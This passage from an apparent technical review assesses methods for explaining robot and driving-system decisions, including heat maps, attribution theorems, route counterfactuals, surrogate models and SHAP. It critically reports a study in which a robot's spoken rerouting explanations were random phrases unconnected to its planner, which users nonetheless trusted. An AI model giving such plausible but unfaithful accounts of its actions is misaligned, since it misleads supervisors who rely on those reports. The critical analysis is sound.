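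The results depended heavily on whether the test altered the image in the same way as the method that made the map. When Huber and colleagues changed the colours or noise used to make the maps, some methods improved on the random-colour test and fell to about the baseline on the black-colour test. Blurring did not avoid the problem.

Grad-CAM was not in this benchmark and does not alter the image, so the ranking of methods is weak evidence about the rail robot. The warning about the test still applies, because Lee used only Gaussian blur, which the network may never have encountered in training. A sharp change in speed could therefore mean that the blurred region mattered to the decision or that the network was reacting to the blur itself. Repeating the test with grey patches, noise and realistic replacements would help distinguish these explanations.

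### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, investigated whether some methods can support the conclusions people draw from them at all. An attribution is the score that a method gives to each part of the input. The theorems cover methods with two properties:

- Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the network's output for this input and its average output for a set of reference inputs.
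- Linearity means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. Suppose an engineer uses their scores to decide whether brightening a patch would make the robot faster or slower. Sensitivity is how often the engineer detects one of these behaviours when it is present, and specificity is how often they rule it out when it is absent. With random guessing, the two rates add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, in the worst case over the possible networks, no rule based only on the scores can do better than random guessing.

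The proof constructs two networks that behave in opposite ways near the actual image but receive the same score. This is possible because the score also depends on how the network behaves at the reference inputs, which may be very different from the image. Changing the network's behaviour far from the image can therefore give the patch any score without changing the behaviour near it.

The theorem applies only when the features can vary continuously around their actual values and some reference inputs lie outside the range of changes the engineer is asking about. The family of possible networks must also be flexible enough to include the constructed examples, as ordinary neural networks of reasonable size are. The result does not hold for purely linear models, which most methods describe correctly.

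The theorem does not apply directly to Grad-CAM, which is not complete because its values do not generally add up to the difference in speed. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that a plain gradient reliably shows whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change in one feature. This guarantee does not cover Grad-CAM, because Grad-CAM averages gradients across the image. Blurring or removing a worker is also too large a change for the guarantee to cover. *TuringPAI* used Integrated Gradients, which is complete, to map a car's planned path and compared the maps only by eye, so the theorem does bear on any such conclusion drawn from them.

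A worst-case proof does not show how the methods perform on ordinary trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and compared the scores with the effects of changing the inputs. On the three image datasets, all five methods they tried, including plain gradients, performed close to random guessing. The simpler methods sometimes did much better on tables of data. The image tests looked at single pixels, so they do not show how well a map identifies a whole region, and they did not include Grad-CAM.

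A more recent theorem concerns features that vary together, as neighbouring pixels do. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Here, unlike earlier, "complete" means that the ranking orders all the features. The proof relies on the fact that equally good models can use these features differently. Retraining the rail robot's network could therefore change which of two similar regions ranks higher, even if the robot drives just as well.

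Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining the question precisely and running the network many times on altered inputs. In their example with ten features, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a relevant sensitivity more than 90% of the time without false alarms. At the rail robot's rate of ten decisions a second, that would take 33 minutes, which is acceptable before commissioning but too slow during a patrol. Testing one region with a few realistic changes would take far fewer runs.

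### Recent tests on robots and cars

The best recent evidence for heat maps comes from Agrawal and colleagues, who tested their maps of robot-arm policies in simulation. At each new observation, they hid the image patches that the map ranked highest and let the robot act on what remained. They compared this with hiding the same number of patches at random. On a set of 50 tasks, the success rate was 65.8% with a random 10% of the patches hidden and 18.8% with the top-ranked 10% hidden. On a second set of tasks, the success rate was 84.5% with a random 10% hidden and 59.5% with the top-ranked 10% hidden. When they hid 30% of the patches on this second set, the rates were 80.5% and 5.2%.

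These gaps are large enough to show that the maps highlighted regions the robot's decisions depended on. Maps of a learned robot policy can therefore pass a demanding test even when they also highlight image corners that look irrelevant. The comparison with a rival method is less convincing because Agrawal and colleagues tuned their own method's settings on this kind of test but left the rival method's settings at their published values.

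Agrawal and colleagues also measured how far hiding patches changed the robot's planned actions at a single moment. On the 50 tasks, the rival method's patches had a slightly larger effect by this measure, but hiding the patches chosen by their own method did more damage when the robot acted on the altered images. In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) found a similar difference when they removed whole inputs, such as a camera view or the written instruction, during 30 robot-arm tasks. Rerunning the task with inputs removed identified those needed for success more faithfully than measuring the immediate change in action.

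The rail robot's new speed affects which image it receives next and is itself an input to the next decision, so a paired test on single images might miss effects that build up during a patrol. To measure the combined effect, an engineer could blur the highlighted regions throughout a simulated round and count how many metres the robot covers too quickly.

Some defenders of heat maps prefer to use them to compare many situations rather than to explain one decision. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* treats them as a quantitative tool for tracking what agents attend to. It describes earlier work in which Atari agents' attention moved closer to human gaze during training as their performance improved. *Can Attribution Predict Planning Errors?* looks for warning signs in the maps of three driving systems. It fits its statistics on 80% of the scenes and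 tests them on the other 20%, using 20 random splits. A warning can be useful without explaining the decision if it predicts errors in scenes the researchers did not use to develop it.

Other researchers alter recognisable objects instead of whatever the map highlights. *VLA-Trace* (2026) masks the target object, the gripper, the robot's body or the background to check whether the regions a robot attends to are needed for its actions. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) compares how much the planned path changes when a pedestrian is removed from a driving scene with how much it changes when only the lighting is altered. A separate detector found the pedestrian in all the original images, in 8.5% of those with the pedestrian removed and in 89.9% of the relit ones, which confirms that the edits mostly worked as intended.

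The rail robot's makers could run a cleaner version of this test in their simulated Unity warehouse, where they can delete a worker and render the scene again without leaving a blur. They could also replace the worker with a crate that gives the image the same entropy. If the robot slows as much for the crate as for the worker, it is probably responding to visual variety, even if the heat map highlights the worker brightly.

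## Explaining why the robot chose a route

The rail robot runs round a single loop and has no route to choose, but a free-moving robot must choose one at every junction, and most of its reasons don't appear in the current camera image. It may turn left because it checked the right-hand aisle five minutes ago, because its battery won't last for the longer round, or because a delivery will fill the other corridor at six o'clock. A heat map over the picture of the junction would still highlight something, perhaps a door frame, which a supervisor could mistake for the reason.

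Some planners use images of places the robot hasn't reached yet. In *Commonsense-Grounded Path Planning from Abstract Instructions* (2026), a robot chooses its route from an instruction as vague as "carefully" and pictures of each region, which in a supermarket could come from the surveillance cameras. Nobody tells it in advance how strongly to avoid each region. An explanation of its route would have to show which region the robot avoided and what was in that region's picture.

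### Two routes and a formula

Suppose a planner scores each possible route with the formula

cost = metres + 3 × people − 2 × minutes since last visit

and takes the cheapest. Each person the robot expects to meet counts as three extra metres, and each minute since its last visit takes two metres off. The supervisor expected route A, which is shorter, but the robot took route B.

| | Route A | Route B | A minus B |
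|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 120 m: 120 | 150 m: 150 | −30 |
| People | 20: +60 | 2: +6 | +54 |
| Time since last visit | 10 min: −20 | 15 min: −30 | +10 |
| Cost | 160 | 126 | +34 |

The last column is enough to explain why the robot chose route B. Route B is 30 metres longer than route A, but avoiding 18 people outweighs the extra distance, and B had also gone longer without a visit. The robot would have chosen route A if eight people or fewer had been on it, because its cost would then have been at most 124.

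The column also lets the supervisor question how the formula treats crowds. This formula sends the robot away from them, which suits a robot that must not get in people's way. A supervisor who wants the robot to look for people who have fallen might want it to go toward crowds instead, and would learn from one such table that the weight had the wrong sign.

### Comparing the route with the expected one

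To explain why the robot did not take a particular route, software needs that route to compare with the chosen one. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) argues that software can usually answer "why this rather than that?" only by building a second plan that includes what the person expected. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) says the comparison should include the steps the two plans share, the steps the second plan drops or adds, and the difference in cost.

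The difference in cost is the least useful of these by itself. A supervisor who reads that A would have cost 34 more can't tell what the 34 consists of, because the formula adds metres to people. Showing each term separately, as in the table, solves this for a formula with three terms but works less well for one with thirty.

*Toward Natural Explanations for a Robot's Navigation Plans* presents a method called Why-Plan, which compares the two routes under both the robot's objective and the objective it attributes to the person. If the supervisor cares only about distance, A is better by 30 metres on the supervisor's measure but B is better by 34 on the robot's, so Why-Plan explains that the robot also considers people and visits. The method assumes that the robot and the person know the same facts, including how crowded each route is, but someone in a control room may not know that. If they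 expected A because they thought the aisle was empty, they need to hear about the 20 people, and an explanation based on differing objectives would mislead them.

### The smallest change that would reverse the choice

The threshold of eight people is a different kind of answer, because the supervisor learns from it what would have made their own route the best one and can check that against the video. *Explaining Path Plan Optimality* (Brandão, Coles and Magazzeni, 2021) describes a way to compute such answers for whole maps. The planner divides the walkable floor into polygons and labels each one easy or hard. It counts each metre of easy ground as 1 and each metre of hard ground as 8, then picks the route with the lowest total. A person draws the route they expected, and the program finds the fewest polygons whose labels would have to change for that route to have the lowest total. In one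 example, parts of two staircases would have had to be labelled easy.

Their faster method works in rounds:

1. It finds the cheapest route on the map and adds it to a list of rivals.
2. It finds the smallest set of label changes that makes the expected route cost no more than any rival on the list.
3. It finds the cheapest route on the changed map. If this is the expected route, the method stops. Otherwise it adds the new route to the list and repeats step 2.

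On a map of a campus with 4,935 points, this method took at most 1.6 seconds on a laptop, even when the answer involved 37 polygons. Solving the whole problem at once took between about 60 and 85 seconds, and a more general search failed to answer the three hardest questions within an hour. The first method would therefore be quick enough for a supervisor who has just seen a robot turn the wrong way.

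The answers can still be hard to use, because several changes may be equally small. One of Brandão and colleagues' questions had 22 different answers, each involving 37 polygons. With the two patrol routes, the choice can be reversed by taking 12 people off route A, adding 12 to route B, or any combination of the two totaling 12, so there are 13 equally small answers. If a program prints one at random, the supervisor may read that B was too empty when they wanted to hear that A was too full.

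Other questions can't be answered in the form they are asked. For example, a supervisor might ask how recently the robot would have to have visited B to prefer A. But even if it had just left B, B would have a cost of 156 and the robot would still choose it. When a request is impossible, Brandão and colleagues' program explains a similar route that could have been the lowest-cost one, and asks whether the person meant that route.

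Patrols also break the method's assumption that every stretch of floor has a positive cost. In the example formula, an empty 20-metre aisle that the robot last visited 15 minutes ago has a cost of 20 − 30 = −10. A planner that adds up costs stretch by stretch could then keep lowering its total by sending the robot round that aisle repeatedly, unless its designers give no credit for repeat passes. Comparing a short list of complete routes, as in the example, avoids this problem.

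A limited battery also complicates the answer. *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (2025) studies shortest routes with a limited budget for road tolls. In its example, the smallest change that stops the best route from using one road is a lower toll on a different road. A patrol robot might likewise skip the loading bay because a steep ramp elsewhere uses up the battery. When the paper looked for the smallest changes that would move a route away from its first stop, about half of the new routes differed only slightly from the old one and the rest were completely new. A supervisor should therefore not assume that a small change in conditions will alter the route only slightly.

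Supervisors rarely want to draw a whole route. Alsheeb and Brandão (2023) extended the approach to road networks, where a person can ask why the fastest route does not pass through a particular place. Their answers refer to closures, one-way rules, speed limits and congestion, which are easier to recognise than relabelled polygons. *Why is My Route Different Today?* (2025) starts from the route the software chose and looks for map changes that would make it a shortest route. This suits a supervisor who knows yesterday's round and wants to know which blocked or slow corridor explains today's.

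Brandão and colleagues tested their explanations on 19 people with at least a year's experience of planning software. Participants saw a map and two routes, guessed which was faster, and then saw the right answer with an explanation. They did this six times on each of two maps, with a different kind of explanation for each map. The median participant guessed correctly 80% of the time when the explanations gave one smallest change, and 65% when they gave only the two travel times. The median was also 65% when the explanations listed all the smallest changes, up to 27 of them. Participants also felt more able to change the map to get the route they wanted when shown the single change (median rating 6 out of 7) than when shown the travel times (3 out of 7).

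The measure is good because it tests whether people can predict the planner. But the gap is only about one more correct guess in six, and only 12 or 13 people saw each kind of explanation. Night guards may also learn less from a recoloured map than planning experts do, and Brandão and colleagues leave tests with lay users to future work.

### Which obstacle caused the detour

A robot can also change its route to avoid an obstacle. Most navigation software has one planner for the whole route and another, the local planner, that steers around obstacles in the next few metres. *Towards Fast Visual Explanations of Local Path Planning with LIME and GAN* (Halilovic and Krivic, 2024) explains the local planner's decisions with LIME, which fits a simple model to a complicated one around a single decision.

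The program takes as inputs the robot's map of nearby obstacles, its planned route and its current velocity. It removes obstacles from the map in various combinations, runs the local planner on each altered map, and measures how far the resulting path strays from the planned route. It then fits a linear formula with one coefficient per obstacle and colours each obstacle on the map green if it increased the deviation or red if it reduced it. In one laboratory test, a rubbish bin suddenly blocked the doorway that a robot was heading for, and the robot used an adjacent doorway instead. The program attributed the deviation mainly to the bin and, to a lesser extent, to a second obstacle.

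The linear formula is the weak point. Suppose two pallets stand one behind the other in a corridor, either of which would block it alone, and the robot makes a 10-metre detour. The robot needs the detour unless both pallets are removed. But a linear formula fitted with equal weight to all four combinations of pallets present or absent attributes 5 metres of the detour to each pallet, so a supervisor who has one moved will expect the detour to halve and will see no change.

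The result also depends on how large a neighbourhood the program explores. *MASALA*, by Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues, shows that a suitable size is hard to choose and that no single size fits every decision.

LIME was also too slow to explain every decision of a planner that runs every 200 milliseconds. Halilovic and Krivic therefore trained a second network on 240 of LIME's pictures to draw similar ones directly, which took a quarter of a second per picture. They judged the new pictures by eye and found some distortion but the same main causes. Because the second network imitates LIME's explanations without running the planner, a maker would have to check it against LIME in each new building. Both LIME and the second network can explain why the robot swerved, but not why it chose a particular corridor.

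### Putting the route into words

A supervisor who was watching another screen may first want to know where the robot went. In *Verbalization* (2016), Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso built a program that turns a route into sentences at a chosen level of detail. It takes the route, a map with named places, and three settings. Abstraction sets the vocabulary, from coordinates, through distances and turns, to room names. Locality sets whether the account covers the whole route, one floor or the area around one place. Specificity sets whether it describes every stretch or gives only the total.

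For one trip through a building, the most detailed setting produced a sentence naming each corridor, the lift, a bridge and a kitchen. A short setting produced "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor." Across 24 routes, detailed accounts averaged between 55 and 104 words, and general ones between 10 and 18. The evaluation counted words and did not involve readers.

These accounts are faithful because the program fills templates from the route itself, but they contain no reasons. A patrol robot's templates could include reasons, such as "I took the longer aisle because I expected 20 people in the short one." *I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (2024) replaces the templates with a large language model that narrates from the robot's sensor data and analyses failures. In its evaluation, this made recovery from failures more efficient. The wording is more flexible, but somebody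 has to check that each sentence matches the log.

Two experiments tested how descriptions of a robot's behaviour affect people who have other work to do. Rosenthal, Vichivanives and Carter, in *The Impact of Route Descriptions on Human Expectations for Robot Navigation*, gave participants a route description, asked them to predict the path, and then had them track dots on a screen while the robot drove. The type of description significantly affected how well they predicted the path. Participants paid the least attention to the robot when the description was concise and they did not have to rotate or convert it in their heads. "Left at the cold store" should therefore work better in a control room than compass bearings.

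Rosenthal and Carter (2021) also gave supervisors a second task and measured how willing they were to work on it while the robot acted alone. They found that explaining the robot's expected behaviour helped counteract the novelty of a new robot in an unfamiliar place. However, it is only better for supervisors to watch the robot less if it drives well.

### Explanations from vision-language models

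A vision-language model produces text about a picture, so it is an easy way to generate speech for a robot. Sotomi, Kodi and Arab (2025) fitted one to a small wheeled robot making deliveries in a hallway and a workshop in *Trust Through Transparency*. One network captions the camera image, another makes a Grad-CAM heat map, and a language model combines the caption with a summary of the heat map into a spoken sentence that begins "I see".

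The robot's statement about rerouting does not come from its planner. The language model is instructed to end with "a random suitable rerouting phrase of your choice". In the published procedure, the robot also explains itself before it updates its path, so it could say it is going left around a group and then go right. The explanations were also late, taking 20 seconds on average and up to 51, while an autonomous run with explanations lasted about 23 seconds.

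Thirty students and faculty members watched the robot and filled in a survey. Of these, 73% agreed that the explanations helped them understand its decisions, and 67% agreed that the explanations increased their trust. Sotomi and colleagues report an overall preference score of 76.7% for explanations, but their formula and counts (22 in favour, six neutral) give 83.3%. They also report that the system's output agreed with human labels on 82% of 196 images, but those labels covered only what was in the pictures, not why the robot turned.

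The survey results should concern anyone buying such a system, because most participants said they understood the robot better after hearing sentences that did not come from its planner. Nobody asked them to predict the robot's next move or to spot a false explanation, so the study measured only how plausible the explanations seemed.

A language model can give a more faithful explanation of a route if it runs before the planner. In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026), people describe in their own words how they want a robot to move, for example whether it should take a longer route to stay away from others. Language models turn these descriptions into rules and then into weights for the planner, with an explanation of each. Participants in a user study rated the output of two models and found both acceptable. The study did not run the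 weights on a robot, but if a planner used them, the explanation would describe something that influenced the route.

In *Explainable Robot Navigation*, Halilovic (2025) summarises his own user study, which found that people mostly prefer explanations that combine a picture with text. The summary does not give the number of participants or the size of the majority. In AIhub's *Interview with Amar Halilovic* (2025), he adds that people's expectations change with urgency and when something has failed.

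His latest proposal, *Parametric User Abstractions for Controllable and Adaptive Explanation in Human–Robot Interaction* (2026), written with Hasic and Krivic, would let a robot learn these preferences. If a chair blocks the aisle, one person gets a short sentence and another gets a marked map with the same content. The robot estimates each preference as α/(α + β), where every approval adds one to α and every rejection adds one to β. With both starting at 1, three approvals and one rejection give 4/6, or 67%. The proposal is conceptual and includes no user test. The robot would also be learning what supervisors like, which may not be what informs them best. Brandão and colleagues' participants rated the full list of changes about as highly as the single change, although they learned less from the full list.

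### When a learned policy picks the route

Most of these methods need a planner with explicit costs. A learned policy may instead map its inputs directly to a turn. Such a policy does not contain the weights 3 and −2, so nobody can print the table of differences or calculate a threshold from a formula.

An engineer can still search for the threshold by running the policy again with 19 people on route A, then 18, and so on. If the robot switches to A at eight, that is a fact about the policy, and the supervisor can use it in the same way. But the engineer has to try every number, because a network could choose A at eight people and B again at five.

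A second way to explain a route is to simulate the alternatives. *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies* (2024) compares what a robot's policy and a person's suggested path would each achieve on average when part of the situation is unknown. In one case, a robot was looking for a hidden target, and the explanation was that its policy would find the target about twice as often as the suggested path. For a patrol robot, the explanation would compare the average number of people met and overdue aisles checked on each route. The supervisor would learn whether the choice was good, but not what in the input caused it, and the averages are only as accurate as the simulator.

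Designers can also confine the learning to one part of the system. *CF-OPT* (2024) gives examples in which software learns to read a picture of a game map and then computes a shortest path. The method finds a small change to the picture that would make another path the best one, such as extending a mountain range to the bottom edge. The robot in *Generating high-quality explanations for navigation in partially-revealed environments* (2021) estimates how likely each unexplored part of a building is to lead to its goal. It explained one bad choice by reporting that it had given a classroom far too high a probability of leading to the goal, which showed the developers what to correct. A buyer who wants explainable routes should prefer this arrangement, in which a network predicts crowds or blockages and an ordinary formula compares the routes.

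### Patrols randomised on purpose

An intruder who can count people and knows the example formula can predict the robot's route, so some patrols choose routes at random. Suppose the goods along route A are worth 3 and those along route B are worth 1, and an intruder can steal the goods on one route only if the robot takes the other. If the robot takes A with probability p, the intruder gains 3(1 − p) on average by raiding A and p by raiding B. At p = 0.75 both gains are 0.75, so the intruder has no reason to prefer either route.

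If a supervisor asks why the robot took route B tonight, the true answer is that the random draw selected it, and an explanation that cites crowds or doors would be false. A smallest-change explanation fails because the robot could have taken the other route without any change to the map. LIME also fails because it cannot tell the effect of an obstacle from chance, and Halilovic and Krivic avoided planners that sample paths at random for this reason. A maker can get around the problem by storing the random number and replaying the decision with it. An investigator would need the same replay after an incident.

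The supervisor can, however, learn the reason for the probabilities and check that the robot keeps to them. Over 40 nights, it should take route A about 30 times. If it takes A 24 times or fewer, which would happen by chance only about 3% of the time, someone should look for a fault. The screen can also list any routes left out of the draw, with the reason, such as a flat battery or a locked door.

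The odds are less sensitive than the result of the draw. Knowing that p is 0.75 does not help an intruder, but one who knows tonight's route can raid the other and gain 1.5 on average, twice as much as without that knowledge. The result should therefore stay hidden from visitors, contractors and most staff until the robot has driven the route. The control room needs the robot's live position to stop it, but not the rest of the plan. A patrol robot should not announce its next turn aloud, as a delivery robot might, and a narration program like *Verbalization*, which can also describe planned routes, should be set to describe only finished ones. The reasons for the odds need protection too, because they show where the valuable goods are.

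Supervisors can also reduce the randomness. If they find B an odd choice and send the robot to A on half the nights when the draw was B, it will take A on 87.5% of nights. An intruder who notices can then raid B and gain 0.875 on average instead of 0.75.

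## Explaining speed by rules, examples and words

Suppose the rail robot slows from 0.83 m/s in a plain aisle to 0.59 m/s at a crowded stall. A heat map would colour part of the picture, perhaps the shoppers, but the supervisor would still have to guess what about them mattered. Engineers could instead explain the slowdown with a rule, a score for each input, a comparison with an empty stall, clips from other patrols or a sentence. Most of these methods need named inputs, such as "people in view" or "current speed", and the pixels of a camera image have no such names.

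### A rule that people can read

The robot could set its speed by a rule simple enough to need no separate explanation. With the example camera and target, the robot's reward implies that v* is 4.15 divided by the image entropy. Beside the stall the entropy rises from 5 to 7 bits, so the speed falls from 0.83 to 0.59 m/s. The rise in entropy is the only reason for the slowdown, and a supervisor could check the result with a calculator.

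The rule's faults, such as speeding up in a dark aisle, are just as easy to find. An engineer could fix that fault with a single line, such as "below 4 bits, drive at 0.6 m/s". To fix it in the network, the engineer would have to change the reward, retrain and test again.

A guard may still not know what 7 bits looks like. A rule based on the number of people in view would be easier to follow, but it would depend on the detection software. If that software missed people, the robot would speed up near them.

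The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the general case for readable models in 2019, writing about high-stakes decisions in fields such as criminal justice. She argued that an explanation of an unreadable model cannot be completely faithful, because a completely faithful explanation would be equivalent to the model and could replace it. She also argued that readable models need not be less accurate, especially when the inputs are meaningful quantities. This second argument applies less directly to a camera-driven robot, because its inputs are pixels, which are not meaningful quantities.

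Lee accepts that people find readable models easier to trust, but argues that such models often lack the capacity to handle camera images and continuous control. He also cites research in which conventional controllers did worse in visually cluttered surroundings. This is a good reason to use a network to recognise people, but a weaker reason to use one to choose a speed that a formula can calculate.

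To justify the network, Lee's team would have to show that it beats the formula, not just fixed speeds, on a measure supervisors value, such as falls detected per hour of patrol. Anyone who preferred the formula would have to show that it drives acceptably on real video, where entropy fluctuates. A fluctuation of 0.2 bits changes the speed by less than 0.02 m/s at the stall, but by about 0.1 m/s in a dark aisle at 3 bits. Averaging over one second would smooth this out, but the robot would travel most of another metre before reacting.

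Readable rules can also change a robot's speed gradually instead of in steps at fixed thresholds. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI analysis of brake control in CARLA*, studied three ways of braking a car in a driving simulator. One policy brakes by fixed steps when, for example, the time to a collision falls below a threshold. Another, the reference policy, scores four risks from 0 to 1, based on the distance to the vehicle ahead, the time to collision, the closing speed and the number of vehicles nearby, and combines the scores into a continuous brake command. A patrol robot could score crowding and poor light in the same way and slow down in proportion, and an engineer could still read every step.

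### A readable copy of the network

If a maker keeps the network, engineers can train a simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate it, and then explain the surrogate. In *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas, 2022), a network docked a simulated vessel while a surrogate running beside it supplied the explanations. *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues, 2022) improved the method and tested it in more detail.

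A linear model tree sorts each situation by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the vessel is within a certain distance of its berth. Each series ends in a leaf, which holds a linear formula for the command. The program picks questions and fits formulas to keep the squared difference between the tree's commands and the network's small. A patrol robot's tree might have this formula in the leaf for images above 6 bits:

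speed = 0.90 − 0.06 × entropy + 0.10 × current speed

As the robot reaches the stall at 0.83 m/s, the formula gives 0.56 m/s, close to the network's 0.59. Gjærum and colleagues turn such a formula into an explanation by dividing each term by the total size of all the terms, leaving out the constant. This gives entropy a score of −83% and current speed +17%. These percentages are relative to an imaginary picture with no entropy, but the supervisor is comparing the stall with the aisle the robot has just left. They also leave out the questions that led to the leaf, although entropy passing 6 bits may have been the main reason for the slowdown.

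The docking network sets five thruster commands. To measure how well a tree matched it, Gjærum and colleagues recorded the network's runs from 1,000 starting points and kept 150 of these for the final test. Their best tree had 312 leaves, and its commands differed from the network's by an average of 1.3% to 2.2% of each command's range. A tree built by their older method had 467 leaves and errors of 3.8% to 7.8%. Much of the improvement came from making the tree test the vessel's position first, then obstacles, then the vessel's speed.

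A tree that made only small errors in single commands could still fail to dock. When the researchers let the trees steer, all three failed from a start where the network docked by a path close to the harbour's edge. For another difficult start, the article's text reports that two of the trees finished, but its captions report three failures. From an easier start, the best tree reached the berth by a different route from the network's. Comparing commands at the same moment therefore does not show how far two controllers' paths will diverge once each controller's errors affect its later positions.

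Wang and colleagues measured agreement with R², which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a model that does no better than always predicting the average. Their surrogates scored between 0.955 and 0.992 on moments held back for testing. But most of those moments involved no braking, and for the learned policy in one simulated town, the car braked in only 4% of them. If all of that surrogate's error fell in those moments, its typical error while braking would be 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. The team also appears to have split individual moments at random, so nearly identical neighbouring moments could end up in both the training and the test data. A maker of patrol robots should hold back whole rounds instead, and report errors separately for places where the robot changed speed.

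When the surrogate and the network disagree, the explanation does not describe how the robot's actual speed was chosen. In the dim aisle, a tree might give 0.6 m/s while the network outputs 1.1 m/s. The dashboard can calculate both speeds at every decision, so it could hide the explanation whenever they differ by more than, say, 0.1 m/s. The difference might also warn supervisors that the scene is unusual.

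A tree can closely match the network while responding to something different. In the simulated warehouse, crowds and visual variety occur together, so a tree that received only the number of people could still match the network closely. The explanation drawn from the tree would then be that the robot slowed at the stall because of people, even if the network was responding to patterns. Engineers would need scenes that have one without the other, such as a group in plain overalls and an unattended stall covered in posters.

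Gjærum and colleagues point out that a tree that imitated the network well enough could replace it, which would make the explanations exact. Their trees did not imitate the network that well, and even the smallest, with 100 leaves, was too large for a person to understand as a whole.

### A score for each input

SHAP, which Lee rejected as too slow, divides the difference between a typical decision and the actual one among the inputs. It switches the inputs from typical to actual values one at a time, records how much the output changes, and averages each input's changes over every possible order. Suppose the robot has already begun to slow beside the stall, and an engineer gets these speeds by changing the picture and the current speed separately.

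| Picture | Current speed | New speed chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Typical aisle | Typical | 0.80 m/s |
| Crowded stall | Typical | 0.64 m/s |
| Typical aisle | Actual, already lower | 0.77 m/s |
| Crowded stall | Actual, already lower | 0.59 m/s |

Changing the picture lowers the speed by 0.16 m/s if it is changed before the current speed and by 0.18 m/s if it is changed after, so the picture's score is the average, −0.17. The current speed's score, calculated the same way, is −0.04, and together the two scores account for the full drop of 0.21 m/s. The supervisor learns that the robot is slow mostly because of the stall and partly because it was already slowing, which a heat map cannot show.

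The computing time depends on the version of SHAP. *Using Shapley Additive Explanations to Explain a Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Remman and Lekkas) applies SHAP to a network that set the forward and turning speed of a small simulated robot, the TurtleBot3. The general version, Kernel SHAP, produced an explanation about every two seconds. Deep SHAP, which uses the network's structure, produced 14.5 per second, more than the rail robot's ten decisions per second. However, the TurtleBot3's network has only 182 inputs, nearly all lidar distances, while the rail robot's image alone has 12,288 numbers.

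Remman and Lekkas coloured lidar points red if they raised the command and blue if they lowered it, which avoids the confusion over signs in Grad-CAM. The points on a column straight ahead were blue for forward speed, as a person would expect. Distant walls also received large scores. The researchers suspect this is because the network had memorised the only map it trained on, which would be worth knowing before installing a robot in another building.

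The scores often changed drastically from one step to the next. Remman and Lekkas averaged them over clusters of neighbouring points, which made the display tidier, but they acknowledge that this could hide some of what drives the network. A patrol dashboard would probably work better if it gave one score per input for the whole slowdown instead of refreshing the scores ten times a second.

Wang and colleagues applied SHAP to their surrogates, which had 14 named inputs, including the car's speed and its previous brake command. The distance to the vehicle ahead had the most influence on both the reference policy and a policy trained to copy it. In Town05, one of the two simulated towns, the previous brake command mattered much more for the copy than for the original.

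In situations that met a hand-written definition of risk, the car used the stronger of two brake commands, the learned copy's and one calculated from the reference policy's rules. This fallback was active in 78.55% of logged moments in the other town, Town10HD, but in only 0.084% in Town05. The input rankings for the copy and the original had a correlation of 0.85 in Town10HD and 0.28 in Town05, so much of the apparent similarity in Town10HD may have come from the hand-written code. A patrol robot also has speed limits, an emergency stop and an operator who can override it. Its log should record which of these, if any, set the speed, because otherwise SHAP will treat their effects as the network's.

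SHAP also tests combinations of inputs that may never occur, such as a picture of a packed stall with a current speed of 1.5 m/s. The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues also applies to its scores.

### The speed without the people

A supervisor may find a counterfactual explanation easier to use, such as "without the people, it would drive at 0.83 m/s". In *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026) place counterfactual questions on the highest of three levels of causal reasoning, above noticing regularities and predicting the effects of an action. Their review lists linear model trees as a way to answer them in real time.

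A readable rule immediately shows what would have to change for the robot to drive at a different speed. For it to pass the stall at 0.7 m/s, the entropy would have to be 5.9 bits. A tree requires more care because each formula holds only within its own leaf. Solving the example formula for 0.7 m/s gives an entropy of 4.7 bits, but that is below the leaf's limit of 6 bits, so the program has to look for the answer in another leaf.

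Named inputs make it easy to remove something from the scene. Wang and colleagues represent an empty road by setting the distance to the vehicle ahead to 999. The time to collision has to change too, or the input would describe an imminent crash with a vehicle that isn't there.

For a network that reads images, someone has to edit the customers out of the picture of the stall, and nobody knows exactly what was behind them. Suppose an editing program fills the gap with plain floor and the entropy falls to 5 bits. A controller that followed the formula would then drive at 0.83 m/s. If the program fills the gap with patterned crates instead, the entropy might be 6.5 bits and the speed 0.64 m/s. Neither picture contains any people, but the speeds differ by 0.19 m/s. An image generator might produce more convincing crates, but they would still be made up. The network that repaints real images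 in the simulator's style could then change the edited area further.

The rail robot has a better source of pictures because it can locate itself to the nearest barcode. Its makers could retrieve images of the same stall from quiet hours and run the controller on them. The lighting and the goods on display would also differ, so the dashboard should give the range of speeds from several quiet images rather than a single speed.

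The makers also have to decide which current speed to give the network. If they swap the picture but keep the speed of a robot that has already slowed, the network may output a lower speed than it would have at an empty stall. To find out how the robot would have driven if the people had never been there, they would have to replay the approach from several metres back.

### Chosen moments from many patrols

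None of these explanations shows whether the robot usually behaves this way beside a crowd. A policy summary is a small set of moments from many patrols, chosen to give the supervisor an idea of how the robot generally behaves. In the stall case, the summary might consist of clips of the robot passing other crowds and a few of it passing empty stalls.

A summary depends heavily on how the program picks the moments. *xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes one well-known method, HIGHLIGHTS, which selects situations where the agent's decision has a large effect on its expected reward. A common way to calculate this effect is to subtract the average expected reward over all actions from the expected reward of the best action.

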